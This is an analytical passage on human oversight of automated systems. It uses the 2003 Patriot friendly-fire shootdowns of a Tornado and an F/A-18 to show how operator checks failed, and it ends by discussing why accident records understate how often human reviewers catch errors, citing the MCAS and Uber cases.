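Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes the operators' formal authority in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, as in the verified-proposal configuration. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

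The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) covers the first case. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply, and fired in self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

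The crew's check added little because its evidence was not independent of Patriot's. The missing transponder reply was already one of the criteria by which Patriot had classified the Tornado as hostile. The transponder had probably lost power without the pilots knowing. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes for that mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture.

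The Ministry of Defence also found that training had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not given them practice in identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The classification criteria were also very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have.

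After this, commanders wanted a human check before any launch. Hawley explains that they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, a ballistic missile appeared on the display. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once, and its missile hit the F/A-18. The order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

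Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference and thinks the missile's own seeker then found the aircraft by chance. According to a US Central Command summary, in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the battery instead mistook the aircraft for a missile, and the coordination centre above it made the same mistake. In both accounts, a second level of command reviewed the track and did not correct it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile. Hawley considers that unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what they were trained to do.

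### What the Defense Science Board recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot units, radar aircraft and ships did not share enough information. Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which there were about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles.

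There were so many friendly flights that if the system had mistaken even one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew in that position should be suspicious of every alarm, but these crews had learned to trust them.

The board called for more operator involvement and control. But it also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine engagements succeeding and the ninth probably succeeding too. Slower, more deliberate review might have spared the two aircraft but also let a ballistic missile through, which is again the problem of wrong overrides.

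Hawley doubts that more control on paper is enough, because an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in Hawley's view, in effect fully automatic. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already revealed misclassified targets, but developers did not fully correct the problem and operators' training never covered it. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training times were still too short for such a complex job.

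### The errors that do not reach an accident report

Accident investigations cover errors that nobody caught. When a reviewer catches an error, there is usually no accident or inquiry, and often no record. For example, Patriot missile crews also had close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, according to Hawley, but these are known only from anecdotes.

Accidents alone are not enough to calculate a catch rate, because they exclude the errors that people caught. Hawley reports that two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units in 2003, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. That figure leaves out every occasion on which a crew recognised a friendly aircraft and held fire. The same two accidents are consistent with a catch rate of zero if crews never did so, 90 per cent if they did so 18 times, and 99 per cent if they did so 198 times.

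The three MCAS flights have a similar problem. One of the three crews landed safely, but investigators examined that flight because the aircraft crashed on its next one. Had an engineer found the faulty sensor overnight, the crew's success might have been recorded only in a maintenance log. The sample is therefore weak evidence of how a typical crew would have done.

Uber's records also over-represent interventions that ended badly. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In one of them, the operator avoided an oncoming vehicle by swerving, but hit a parked car. If the parked car had not been there, the list would not have included this intervention.

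Uber collected some of the missing information. After taking control, the operator could press a button on the tablet to mark the event as critical. A company could replay such events in simulation, as Uber and Volvo did with the crash, and count how many would have ended in a collision without the operator. It would still have to search the recordings for harmless errors that the operator missed, such as the software failing to recognise a pedestrian who stepped back in time.
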